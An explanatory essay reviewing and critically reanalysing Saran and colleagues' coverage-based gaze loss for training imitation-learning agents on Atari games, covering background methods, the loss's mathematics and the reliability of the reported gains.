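# Akanksha Saran's "Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze"

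## Why use a demonstrator's gaze to train an imitation learner?

Akanksha Saran, Ruohan Zhang, Elaine Schaertl Short and Scott Niekum propose, in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, a way to use eye tracking when a program learns a task from human demonstrations. They add a term to the training objective, the coverage-based gaze loss (CGL), which pushes the program's image network to respond where the demonstrator looked. Their main claim is that CGL improves three existing learning methods by an average of 95%, 343% and 390% across 20 Atari video games, and that the trained program needs no gaze data to play. They first posted the paper in February 2020 and published it in May 2021 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

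Saran did this work at the University of Texas at Austin, where she earned her doctorate, after several studies of gaze in robotics. In 2018 she and her colleagues built a system that lets a robot estimate in real time where a person is looking. In 2019, with Short, Niekum and Andrea Thomaz, she studied where people look while they teach a robot. Gaze data improved the learning of a single-step task by up to 67%, but improved telling apart the steps of a longer task by only up to 6%. She also co-wrote a 2020 review of gaze research in AI with Zhang, Niekum and others. In 2022 and 2023 she published on interaction-grounded learning, where a system has to work out from people's reactions whether it did well, without an explicit reward.

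### Three ways to learn from demonstrations

Imitation learning means training an agent, a program that chooses actions, from demonstrations of a task instead of from a hand-written reward. Take Breakout. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball up into a wall of bricks. A demonstration is a recording of someone playing: a long series of screens, each with the key that the player pressed. From this the agent has to learn a policy, a rule that takes in the current screen and gives out an action. (One frame doesn't reveal which way the ball is travelling, so the "state" that the policy takes in is usually a stack of four frames, in grey and 84 pixels on each side.)

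Behavioral cloning (BC) treats this as ordinary supervised learning. A neural network takes in the state $s_t$ and assigns a probability to each of the 18 possible Atari actions. Training adjusts the network to lower

$$J = -\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action that the player took. The sum shrinks as the network puts more probability on the player's real choices. BC never has to run the game during training, which makes it cheap. But it does need the demonstrator's actions, and an ordinary video of somebody playing Breakout doesn't include the key presses.

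*Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (BCO; Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) got around this by having the agent infer the missing actions. The agent first acts at random and records what happens. It uses these records to fit an inverse dynamics model, $P(a \mid s_t, s_{t+1})$, the probability that action $a$ turned one state into the next. If the paddle has shifted left between two Breakout frames, the model should infer the action "left". The agent then runs the model over the demonstrator's frames, takes the most likely action at each step, and clones those actions. The method depends on the inverse model's accuracy, because the policy learns to copy any wrong actions the model infers.

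The third method, T-REX, doesn't copy actions at all. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, start from demonstrations in order from worst to best and train a network to assign each state a reward $\hat r(s)$, so that better demonstrations add up to more. For a worse demonstration $\tau_i$ and a better one $\tau_j$, training raises

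$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}.$$

In practice they compare short snippets, which yields many training pairs from a few recordings. A second agent then plays the game by trial and error to collect as much of the learned reward as it can. This agent can outperform the demonstrator, and Brown and colleagues often got more than twice the score of the best demonstration. But a misreading of the screen causes harm earlier than in BC, because it leads the agent to pursue the wrong reward, however well it plays.

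### How a learner picks the wrong cue

Suppose the Breakout player presses "left", probably in response to the ball. The ball covers only a handful of pixels, and the screen also shows the paddle, the remaining bricks and the score. The recording doesn't mark which of these mattered. With few demonstrations, many irrelevant features will coincide with "left" by chance often enough for a network to use them.

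Sometimes the player's next action can't be predicted from the screen alone, even in principle. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *AGIL*, give an example from Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine among enemies. Two identical enemies are on the screen, one to the left of the submarine and one above it. The right prediction is "left" if the player is going after the first and "up" if it's the second, and only the player's gaze shows which enemy is the target.

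A worse version of the problem remains even when the agent predicts the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A gets an image of the windshield and the dashboard, while model B gets the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach low training error, but on the road B drives well and A doesn't. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. That rule works in the recordings, but on the road no human brakes first to turn the light on, so A has no cue to brake.

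Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the symptom as low error on recorded data but poor performance once the policy acts on its own. Such shortcuts usually do little harm in ordinary supervised learning because the test data resemble the training data. But an imitation learner's actions change what it sees next, so the accidental correlations may no longer hold.

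De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect on Atari by printing the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. Players tend to repeat actions, so the number predicts the next action well. In Pong, the network given the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the network without it, but scored worse when it played. Across their tasks, agents with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never caught up. Relying on the previous action is a common enough problem that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) is entirely about it.

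Recordings alone can't in general show which parts of a scene cause the demonstrator's actions. If a scene consists of $n$ separate factors, each of which may or may not drive the demonstrator, there are $2^n$ candidate explanations. De Haan and colleagues narrow these down by intervening, either asking the expert what to do in well-chosen states or running candidate policies in the environment and comparing the rewards. Both work, but the first takes the expert's time and the second requires running a possibly bad policy. Gaze is attractive because the demonstrator produces it anyway while performing the task.

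### What gaze adds and what it leaves out

People see sharply only in the central one or two degrees of their visual field, about the width of a finger at arm's length, so they must look directly at part of a screen to see it in detail. An eye tracker records where they look (their overt attention), and in a demanding game this is decent evidence of which objects the player was using.

Gaze is incomplete evidence of what a player attends to, because people can also keep track of things without looking at them, which is called covert attention. A Breakout player can look at the ball while following the paddle in peripheral vision and remembering where the gap in the bricks is, but the eye tracker records only the look at the ball. Looking at an object is therefore a fairly good sign that it mattered, but objects the player didn't look at may have mattered too. A method that discards everything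 outside the gaze could easily discard the paddle. Saran and colleagues make this argument for their loss, which is meant to highlight what the player looked at and leave the rest available.

Gaze can help a learner judge which of the many explanations that fit the recordings equally well are more likely, but it does not prove causation. Drivers also glance at dashboards, so a learner that trusted every glance could again mistake the brake light for a reason to brake.

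### Recording gaze and predicting it

The paper's data come from Atari-HEAD, a public dataset that Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) built by recording four amateur players on 20 games. Ruohan Zhang led both Atari-HEAD and AGIL, and is the second author of the CGL paper. The players worked in 15-minute trials with rests in between, while an eye tracker sampled their gaze 1,000 times a second. The dataset contains 117 hours of play, about 8 million actions and 328 million usable gaze samples. The average tracking error was 0.4 degrees of visual angle, or roughly half a centimetre on a screen 64.6 cm wide, which matters in a game where the ball is tiny.

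Unusually, the game pauses at every frame until the player acts. Holding a key down gives continuous play at 20 frames a second, instead of the normal 60. To explain why the game pauses, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Breakout player at full speed who needs to move left but presses left 287 milliseconds, or 17 frames, later. The recording then pairs the action with the wrong screen, and a cloning algorithm learns from the mismatch. Pausing prevents this and also gives players time to look at everything they need. In Frostbite, one simple screen took a single fixation and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took several eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds.

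Scores were also much higher. The Breakout players averaged 440 points in 15 minutes, while an earlier study at full speed reported a human average of about 32. But this setup is less realistic, because someone driving a car or teaching a robot can't pause the action to look around. Gaze from Atari-HEAD is therefore probably cleaner and more complete than gaze from most real demonstrations.

Raw gaze is a set of points, and a network needs a smoother signal to learn from. The usual approach replaces each fixation with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one visual degree, then scales the resulting map over the image to sum to one. This map is called a gaze heatmap. On an 84-by-84 frame, one degree is about two pixels horizontally and three vertically.

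A second network can then learn to predict the heatmap from the screen. Zhang and colleagues trained one for each game. It takes in four stacked frames, passes them through three convolutional layers that condense the image and three deconvolutional layers that expand it again, and outputs a probability for each location. The training loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

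$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, p) = \sum_{x} h(x)\,\log\frac{h(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Here $h$ is the human heatmap, $p$ is the prediction and $x$ runs over pixels. In the code, Zhang and colleagues add a tiny constant to the fraction and to its denominator, so that a predicted zero doesn't cause a division by zero. The penalty is largest where people looked and the network predicted almost no gaze.

The networks predict gaze accurately, with an average AUC of 0.971 over the 20 games. AUC measures how well a map separates looked-at pixels from the others (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On Breakout, the trained network scored 0.972, while a classic model that predicts gaze from visual contrast alone scored 0.499. So players were looking at what the game required rather than simply at whatever stood out, which is why gaze is useful for imitation.

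Gaze differs between people, though. In the AGIL experiments, the correlation between predicted and real gaze heatmaps fell from 0.478 to 0.387 when the network was trained on one player's gaze and tested on another's.

### Two earlier methods: masking and dropout

Attention Guided Imitation Learning (AGIL) feeds predicted gaze into the policy as an extra image. The gaze network produces a heatmap for each frame, and AGIL multiplies the frame by it pixel by pixel, which darkens everything except the likely targets of attention. The policy network processes the original frame and the masked copy in separate channels and averages their outputs to predict the action. AGIL keeps the original frame because the mask may hide something the player was still using through covert attention or memory.

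Zhang and colleagues tested AGIL on eight games, and it outscored plain imitation trained on the same data in every one. The median gain was about 51%. The smallest was 3.4%, in Freeway, where the plain agent was already close to the maximum score. The largest was 1143.8%, in Breakout, but there the average score only rose from 1.6 to 19.9, which is still low. When the Atari-HEAD team later ran AGIL on all 20 games, it improved scores in 19 of them, by 115% on average.

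Gaze-modulated dropout (GMD) gets gaze into the network without an extra channel. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, at the same rate everywhere, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any few of them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, made the rate depend on gaze in a driving network. After each of the first two convolutional layers, the method works as follows:

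1. Take the gaze map that a separate network has predicted for the current view, and resize it to match the layer's output.
2. Rescale its values to lie between $1-d$ and 1, where $d$ is the highest dropout probability. Each value is now the chance of keeping that location.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each location, and set the location to zero if the number is larger than its chance of being kept.

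With $d = 0.7$, the value Chen and colleagues chose, GMD always keeps activations at the peak of the gaze map and keeps those at a location with no predicted gaze 30% of the time. On driving simulator tracks outside the training data, GMD cut the steering error by 23.5% compared with uniform dropout. It made little difference on tracks the network had already seen, which fits the idea that gaze mainly helps the network ignore scenery. To try GMD on Atari, Saran and colleagues added it to the BCO policy and used an Atari gaze network to predict gaze.

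Both methods still need a gaze map when the agent plays. AGIL's second channel has no input without one. GMD needs one because its network learned from features that are strong near the gaze and mostly absent elsewhere. Removing dropout after training, as engineers normally do, would bring the whole background back at full strength. Chen and colleagues therefore keep using the map, but multiply each location by its chance of being kept instead of switching it on or off at random.

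No human is watching the screen at that point, so the gaze network must predict a map for every frame, and its mistakes become errors in the policy's input. Chen and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the effect. The error on new tracks fell by 28.3% with the driver's real gaze and by 23.5% with predicted gaze. The loss in performance could be larger for an agent that plays badly, since it soon reaches screens that no demonstrator looked at, where the gaze network is also unreliable.

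## How does the coverage-based gaze loss work?

CGL uses gaze only during training, so the agent can play without a gaze map. It adds a penalty that is large when the network responds weakly to a place where the demonstrator looked. Saran and colleagues based the form of this penalty on a comparison of human gaze with the attention of agents that already played well.

### Comparing agents' attention with human gaze

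The agents in this comparison learned from the game score, without demonstrations, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each of six games, Saran and colleagues sampled 100 screens from an agent's own play and made two maps of each screen. The attention map shows which parts of the screen affected the agent's output. To make it, they blurred the screen around one pixel at a time and recorded how much the output changed. The gaze map came from a gaze prediction network because no human had watched these screens.

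They then computed the KL divergence from the gaze map to the attention map. A low value means the agent's attention covers the places where people look. As a control, they compared the gaze maps from each game with the attention maps of the agents for the other five games.

| Gaze from | Same game's agent | Closest other agent | Farthest other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 1.72 | 3.13 (Ms. Pac-Man) | 14.61 (Phoenix) |
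| Breakout | 2.09 | 3.80 (Ms. Pac-Man) | 11.13 (Phoenix) |
| Centipede | 1.86 | 3.34 (Ms. Pac-Man) | 9.86 (Phoenix) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.78 | 4.53 (Asterix) | 13.34 (Phoenix) |
| Phoenix | 3.55 | 3.59 (Ms. Pac-Man) | 10.75 (Breakout) |
| Seaquest | 3.03 | 3.51 (Ms. Pac-Man) | 14.10 (Phoenix) |

The matching agent has the lowest divergence in every row, but only barely for Phoenix. This may be because the Phoenix agent concentrated its attention on a few spots, while the Ms. Pac-Man agent spread its attention thinly over the screen. The divergence is high when a map has almost nothing where people looked, and lower when it covers everything a little. That would also explain why, among the non-matching agents, the Ms. Pac-Man agent has the lowest divergence for all five other games and the Phoenix agent the highest.

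A fairer test for Phoenix is to keep the agent fixed and vary the gaze. The Phoenix agent scores 3.55 against Phoenix gaze and between 9.86 and 14.61 against gaze from the other games, so it does match Phoenix gaze, but loosely. For comparison, a uniform map would score about 4.3 against a single fixation blurred by one visual degree on the Atari-HEAD screen, and less against a broader heatmap.

The control is also weak, since Saran and colleagues themselves treat another game's attention map as equivalent to a random map. Gaze from a different moment of the same game would have been a harder test, because a person and an agent might both favour the middle of the board whatever is happening there, and so match well without following the same objects.

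The comparison also showed that, on one Breakout screen, the agent's attention extended to more regions than the human gaze did. This fits the argument about covert attention, so Saran and colleagues wanted a loss that penalizes a network for missing what the player looked at, but not for responding elsewhere.

### From activations to a penalty

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter produces its own map, or channel, of where its pattern appears. CGL uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels represent fairly abstract features but still keep track of where they are. If the layer has $c$ channels of height $h$ and width $w$, the calculation first has to reduce them to a single map. A 1×1 convolutional filter does this by taking a weighted sum of the channels at each location:

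$$f_{i,j} = \sum_{k=1}^{c} w_k A_{i,j,k}.$$

Here $A_{i,j,k}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at location $(i,j)$, and $w_k$ is that channel's weight. A softmax then turns the map into positive shares that sum to one:

$$f'_{i,j} = \frac{e^{f_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m,n} e^{f_{m,n}}}.$$

The result has the same form as a gaze heatmap $g$, so once the two maps are the same size, KL divergence can compare them:

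$$\mathrm{CGL}(g,f') = \sum_{i,j} g_{i,j}\,\log\frac{g_{i,j}+\epsilon}{f'_{i,j}+\epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$, about $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, only guards against zeros. Training then minimizes a mixture of the original imitation loss and the new term:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{CGL}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original method. Larger values give more weight to gaze and less to the demonstrated actions or rankings, and Saran and colleagues had to search for values that worked.

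The heatmaps come from gaze prediction networks, even though the players' real gaze was available for the training screens. Saran and colleagues did this for consistency with AGIL and GMD, which need predicted gaze when they play. In the experiments with 15 minutes of demonstrations, they trained the gaze network on the same demonstrations, so CGL used no gaze data from other recordings.

Saran and colleagues don't say how they set the weights $w_k$ of the 1×1 filter. If CGL adds no learnable parameters, as they say, the weights must be fixed, for example at an equal value for every channel. Learned weights would add only one number per channel, which is tiny compared with the rest of the network, and could be discarded before the agent plays. Either way, CGL hardly changes the size of the model.

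The filter does affect how tightly the loss constrains the network. CGL applies only to the combined map, so one channel that responds strongly at the gaze location can satisfy it while the other channels respond to something else. CGL also doesn't control how later layers use that channel, so a policy could, in principle, have a map that matches the gaze perfectly and still choose its actions from other features.

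### Where the loss attaches in each method

In BC, CGL acts on the policy network, which passes a single game image through three convolutional layers and then one fully connected layer that outputs the action probabilities. The third convolutional layer produces a 21-by-21 map, the same size as the gaze heatmap, so each cell covers about four by four pixels of the 84-by-84 frame.

BCO has two networks, and CGL applies only to the policy, which chooses actions. The other network, the inverse dynamics model, learns without gaze, so CGL can't correct a wrong action label. It can only influence which parts of the screen the policy uses when learning to reproduce that label. The policy takes four frames as input, and its last convolutional layer produces a 7-by-7 map, which Saran and colleagues enlarge to 84 by 84 to match the heatmap.

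The enlargement adds no detail. Each of the 49 cells still covers a block of 12 by 12 pixels, several times wider than the blur around a fixation. So in BCO the loss can direct the network to the right area, but can't indicate which of two small objects in that area the player was looking at.

For T-REX, CGL helps train the network that predicts rewards. The last of that network's four convolutional layers produces 16 channels of 7 by 7, again enlarged to 84 by 84. Training compares two snippets of play, so the new loss sums CGL over every state in both, while the original ranking loss contributes one term per pair. By this formula, the same $\alpha$ gives gaze much more weight in T-REX than in BC, where each state contributes one action term and one gaze term.

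With T-REX, the gaze loss helps train the reward network but not the PPO agent that later learns to play from that reward. Gaze can therefore help the agent only by improving the reward. In Breakout, for example, if the reward network learns to respond to the ball, the agent may get a more useful signal about how well it is playing.

### A worked example

Take an image with only four cells, and suppose that 70% of the gaze falls on the first cell and 30% on the second. The heatmap is $g = (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0)$. Now consider a network that responds to the two watched cells in the right proportion but puts half of its total activation on the other two, giving $f' = (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25)$. Leaving out the tiny $\epsilon$, the loss is

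$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.35} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.15} = \log 2 \approx 0.69.$$

Another network also puts half of its activation on the unwatched cells, but almost entirely misses the main fixation. Its map is $(0.01, 0.49, 0.25, 0.25)$, and its loss is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.01} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.49} \approx 2.97 - 0.15 \approx 2.83.$$

The excess on the second cell lowers the loss by only 0.15. More generally, if a network distributes activation across the watched cells in the same proportions as the gaze but puts a share $u$ of its activation elsewhere, the loss is $-\log(1-u)$.

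| Activation map | Share on unwatched cells | CGL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.30, 0, 0) | 0% | 0 |
| (0.63, 0.27, 0.05, 0.05) | 10% | 0.11 |
| (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25) | 50% | 0.69 |
| (0.07, 0.03, 0.45, 0.45) | 90% | 2.30 |
| (0.01, 0.49, 0.25, 0.25) | 50% | 2.83 |

Even a network with 90% of its activation in the wrong place gets a lower loss than the one that misses the main fixation. This tolerance comes from the direction of the divergence. If the two maps swapped places in the formula, any activation on a cell with zero gaze would greatly increase the loss. With the same $\epsilon$, the two 50% maps would have losses of about 17.0 and 17.5, so the reversed loss would barely distinguish the network that covers the main fixation from the one that misses it.

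### Does activity outside the gaze go unpenalized?

Saran and colleagues write that CGL has "no penalty for activations where the demonstrator did not pay attention". This is true of the sum itself, because a cell with zero gaze adds nothing to it. The loss doesn't depend on how the network divides its activation among such cells. For example, $(0.35, 0.15, 0.50, 0)$ also gives a loss of 0.69.

But the softmax makes the activations across all cells sum to one, so activation on an unwatched cell leaves less for the watched ones and raises the loss there. In the table, the loss falls steadily as the unwatched share shrinks, and reaches zero only when the activation map equals the heatmap.

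The gradient gives the same answer. When the heatmap sums to one, and again leaving out $\epsilon$, the loss separates into

$$\mathrm{CGL} = \sum_{i,j} g_{i,j}\log g_{i,j} - \sum_{i,j} g_{i,j} f_{i,j} + \log\sum_{i,j} e^{f_{i,j}},$$

and its derivative with respect to the value at any one cell is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CGL}}{\partial f_{i,j}} = f'_{i,j} - g_{i,j}.$$

Training moves each value against its gradient. At an unwatched cell, $g$ is zero, so the gradient is positive and CGL always pushes the value down. For the map that misses the main fixation, the four gradients are $(-0.69, 0.19, 0.25, 0.25)$, so the first cell goes up and the other three go down. The second cell goes down even though the player looked at it, because the map gives it more than its 30% share of the gaze.

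This conflicts with another part of the paper's explanation. Saran and colleagues contrast CGL with a more restrictive loss that would make a network attend to each place in proportion to how often the person looked there, but CGL also reaches its minimum when the network's attention matches exactly that proportion.

A weaker version of their argument still holds. On her website, Saran describes the aim as agents that "at least attend to" what the demonstrator considers important, and CGL does mainly push the network towards those areas. It also leaves the features of unwatched areas in the network. The softmax depends only on differences between cells' values, so a cell with a raw value of 5 gets less than 1% of the share of a cell with a raw value of 10, but 5 may still be a strong signal for the next layer. If the paddle helps to predict the player's action, the imitation loss also works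 against suppressing its features.

In *GABRIL*, a later gaze-based method, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) describe CGL much as Saran and colleagues do, as a penalty for ignoring regions where the human attends. They state explicitly that their own loss is meant to raise activation in watched areas and lower it elsewhere. They also avoid the question of the 1×1 filter by taking the absolute value of each activation, averaging over the channels, applying a softmax and enlarging the map.

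### How much players depend on what they aren't looking at

The downward push on unwatched regions would hardly matter if players based their decisions on what they were looking at. In *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, Krauss and Yairi (2026) tested whether they do, using all 20 games in Atari-HEAD. They trained networks to predict the player's next action and varied the information each network received. To remove peripheral vision, they kept the screen within about six visual degrees of the gaze and replaced the rest with an average frame. Other versions left out the gaze maps, or three earlier screens covering roughly the previous 2.25 seconds.

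Removing the periphery lowered accuracy in every game, by a median of 35.27% to 43.90% depending on what else the network received. Removing the gaze maps lowered it by only 2.11% to 2.76%. These percentages are shares of the network's advantage over always guessing the most common action. The region left after removing the periphery has a radius six times the blur in the CGL heatmaps, so Krauss and Yairi's central region includes a large area that CGL would treat as mostly unwatched.

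The importance of the periphery varies from moment to moment. Krauss and Yairi grouped game states by how well each network predicted the player's action. In the largest group, with 32.5% of states, the best accuracy was around 95% and hardly fell without the periphery. In another group, with 23.0% of states, accuracy fell from about 85% to below 40%. In one example from that group, a Space Invaders player looks at the aliens at the top while their ship sits under a shield, and moves right to get a clear shot. The networks that receive the whole screen predict the move, but those without the periphery predict that the player will fire at once. On such a screen, CGL would raise the response to the aliens and lower the shield's share, even though the player moves because of the shield.

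These figures probably overstate the role of peripheral vision. A player may remember the shield from looking at it a second earlier, while the networks get that information from the periphery because the shield is still on the screen. Krauss and Yairi acknowledge this leakage, and they didn't test the opposite case, with the centre hidden and the periphery visible. Whether the player saw the shield peripherally or remembered it matters little for CGL, because the loss uses only the gaze map for the current state. Banayeeanzade and colleagues partly address this problem by combining gaze from earlier and later frames into each map, with weaker and wider marks for frames further away in time, so an object the player has just checked still counts as watched.

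## What did the Atari experiments find?

Saran and colleagues added CGL to BC, BCO and T-REX and trained agents on each of the 20 games in Atari-HEAD. BC and BCO learned from either 15 or 300 minutes of human play per game. T-REX needs at least two demonstrations to compare, so its smaller dataset was 30 minutes. Each score is the trained agent's average over 30 episodes, or plays of the game.

Saran and colleagues mainly measure relative improvement, which is the new score minus the baseline score, divided by the baseline score. A rise from 100 to 150 points counts as 50%. This lets them average over games with very different scoring, but when the baseline is tiny, a few extra points become a huge percentage. The percentage is undefined when the baseline is zero, so they leave a game out of the average if only its baseline is zero and count it as 0% if both scores are zero.

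### What drives the averages

The mean gains below are the paper's own. The medians, and the means without the most improved game, are calculations from its game-by-game scores.

| Method | Human play | Games improved | Mean gain | Median gain | Mean without the most improved game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 15 min | 19 of 20 | 95.1% | 47% | 42% (Montezuma's Revenge) |
| BC | 300 min | 20 of 20 | 86.2% | 57% | 74% (Venture) |
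| BCO | 15 min | 14 of 20 | 160.9% | 30% | 121% (Centipede) |
| BCO | 300 min | 11 of 20 | 343.6% | 11% | 101% (Centipede) |
| T-REX | 30 min | 15 of 20 | 390.4% | 71% | 177% (Frostbite) |
| T-REX | 300 min | 15 of 20 | 373.6% | 36% | 152% (Demon Attack) |

(For BCO with 300 minutes, Saran and colleagues count 12 improved games, but their scores show 11.)

The BC gains are the smallest on average but the most consistent. With 15 minutes of play, the mean gain is high mainly because Montezuma's Revenge rose from 100 to 1,200 points. Without that game, the mean gain is 42%, close to the median, so a typical game improved by a good amount. Only Enduro's score fell, from 11.7 to 4.2 points, and both scores are negligible next to the 386 that plain BC reached with 300 minutes of play.

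For BCO with 300 minutes, nearly all of the average gain comes from Centipede, where the score rose 4,460%, from 184 to 8,391 points. The median is low because scores didn't change in six of the 18 games in the average, and in five of those both agents scored zero. Saran and colleagues found that BCO couldn't learn an accurate inverse dynamics model for up to seven games. They used a public implementation of BCO and didn't tune it for this dataset.

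The largest T-REX gain with 30 minutes of play is in Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 point to 37. This 3,567% gain accounts for more than half of the 390% average, but 37 points is a very poor score. Plain BC got 1,628 from 15 minutes of play. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the software that all these experiments use, reports a score of 70 for an agent that pressed keys at random.

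The Breakout results are much better evidence. Adding CGL to T-REX raised its score from 46 to 387 with 30 minutes of play, and from 53 to 438 with 300 minutes. The score of 438 is close to the human players' average of 440. It is also about twice the 221 that Brown and colleagues got from T-REX without gaze, though they used different demonstrations.

The same comparison weakens the case for CGL in Seaquest. Adding CGL to T-REX raised the score from 0 to 759, but Brown and colleagues' agent scored 747 without gaze. The two experiments aren't equivalent, because Brown and colleagues used demonstrations from partly trained agents instead of people. Still, the zero may reflect a bad training run more than a need for gaze.

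Saran and colleagues also list the best score that any of their methods achieved in each game. A method with CGL achieved it in 15 of the 20 games, and in eight of those 15 it also beat DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent that learned from the game score. They point out that DQN trained on 200 million samples per game, while the imitation learners had at most 360,000. The second figure understates T-REX's training, because its second stage is reinforcement learning, which ran for 50 million frames in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

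### Tuning and luck

Saran and colleagues tried seven values of $\alpha$, the weight on the gaze loss, for BC and nine each for BCO and T-REX. They don't say what data they used to choose a value, or whether they chose a separate one for each game. Plain BC has no $\alpha$, so they did no comparable search for it.

This matters a lot if they picked $\alpha$ using the same game scores that they reported. If CGL had no effect and scores differed only by luck between training runs, the best of one BC run and seven CGL runs would be a CGL run seven times out of eight. Over 20 games, that gives CGL 17.5 expected wins, which isn't far from the 19 it got. However, the chance differences between runs would have to be large to produce a median gain of 47%.

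The paper's error bars can't show how large it was. They cover the 30 episodes of one trained agent, whereas two networks trained on the same data can play quite differently, because they start from different random weights. There are signs that such differences were big:

- Plain BC scored lower with 300 minutes of play than with 15 in eight of the 20 games. In Alien it fell from 1,575 to 694.
- T-REX with CGL fell from 66,445 to 17,073 in Asterix when it had ten times as much play to learn from.
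- T-REX without gaze fell from 3,846 to 463 in Demon Attack. The 3,698% gain there with 300 minutes depends on this low baseline.

Adding more players with different habits might explain some of these drops, but probably not all.

Zhang and colleagues had also trained BC on Atari-HEAD, averaging its scores over 500 episodes. Their BC agent scored 17,135 points in H.E.R.O., compared with 9,520 for Saran and colleagues' BC agent trained on 300 minutes of data. If Zhang and colleagues' scores are used as the baseline, CGL with 300 minutes of data still scores higher in 18 of 20 games, but its mean gain falls from 86% to 41% and its median gain from 57% to 26%. These figures are rough because the two teams may have chosen actions from the network's output differently. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues later trained eight models per method on their own data, CGL's average gain over BC was only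 1.4%.

### Is CGL better than AGIL?

AGIL, which also takes a gaze-masked copy of the screen as input, improved on BC by 10.1% with 15 minutes of play and 52.3% with 300. Both figures are well below CGL's. Saran and colleagues then gave AGIL's network the ordinary screen in both channels, which kept the number of parameters the same but removed the gaze information. This version still improved on BC, by 1.0% with 15 minutes and 28.4% with 300. They conclude that part of AGIL's advantage comes from its larger network. With 300 minutes, the median improvement across games was slightly higher without gaze (14%) than with it (9%).

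CGL beat AGIL in 15 games with the small dataset and 14 with the large one, so its lead doesn't depend on a few outliers. But CGL's $\alpha$ was tuned, while AGIL ran with its original settings.

AGIL's average gain was also well below the 115% that Zhang and colleagues had found on the same dataset, although about half of their gain came from Breakout alone, where the score rose from 1.3 to 16.1 points. Their AGIL scores are higher than the 300-minute scores of BC with CGL in 14 games, lower in five and equal in one, so it's hard to say which method is better with plenty of data. The case for CGL is stronger with 15 minutes of play, where no earlier AGIL scores contradict it.

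### Does it have to be gaze?

Two comparisons with BCO are fairer because the alternatives had nine settings each, as CGL did. One alternative is gaze-modulated dropout (GMD). The other keeps CGL's loss but replaces the gaze heatmap with a motion map, which marks where the last frame of the four-frame stack differs from the first. If motion worked as well as gaze, there would be little need for an eye tracker.

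In the paper's averages, CGL gained more than both GMD and motion. With 15 minutes of play, it gained 160.9%, against 132.8% for GMD and 134.3% for motion. With 300 minutes, it gained 343.6%, against 211.7% and 212.9%. But these averages cover different sets of games, because a game with a baseline score of zero is left out of a method's average only if that method scored above zero. The averages also include Centipede. The next table leaves it out and compares each pair of methods on the games that count for both.

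| Rival | Human play | Games | Rival's mean gain | CGL's mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMD | 15 min | 13 | 118% | 121% |
| GMD | 300 min | 15 | 113% | 115% |
| Motion | 15 min | 12 | 112% | 131% |
| Motion | 300 min | 16 | 108% | 108% |

CGL's lead almost disappears. With 15 minutes of data it stays ahead of motion, but only because of River Raid, where CGL scored 1,250 points and motion scored 236. Saran and colleagues report that GMD beat CGL in three games with 15 minutes of data and in four with 300. But in their score tables, GMD has the higher average in five games with 15 minutes and in eight with 300, compared with only six for CGL with 300.

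In Centipede, gaze scored higher than motion at both data sizes (5,048 points against 3,234, then 8,391 against 3,668). Outside that game and River Raid, the BCO results give little reason to think human gaze provided the network with more information than motion did. Players often look at moving objects, so the two maps overlap. It's also possible that almost any extra loss on the last convolutional layer would have helped.

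### BCO agents that may be pressing one key

Many of the BCO scores are suspiciously uniform. In Freeway, GMD, motion and CGL all scored 21.30, with a standard error of 0.21, at both data sizes. CGL and motion scored exactly 210 in every episode of Ms. Pac-Man and exactly 2,770 in every episode of Name This Game. In seven of the 14 games that CGL improved with 15 minutes of play, the standard error is zero, so all 30 episodes ended with the same score.

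An agent that always pressed the same key would produce results like these. Bellemare and colleagues tested such an agent by repeating a single action for a whole episode. They tried this with every action and reported the best score for each game. Here are their scores beside the BCO results for 15 minutes of play.

| Game | BCO | BCO with motion | BCO with CGL | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
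| Alien | 0 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 60 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Frostbite | 116 | 81 | 160 | 160 |
| Freeway | 0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.0 |
| Seaquest | 0 | 140 | 140 | 160 |
| Space Invaders | 221 | 285 | 270 | 245 |
| River Raid | 360 | 236 | 1,250 | 1,070 |
| Name This Game | 695 | 2,770 | 2,770 | 3,080 |

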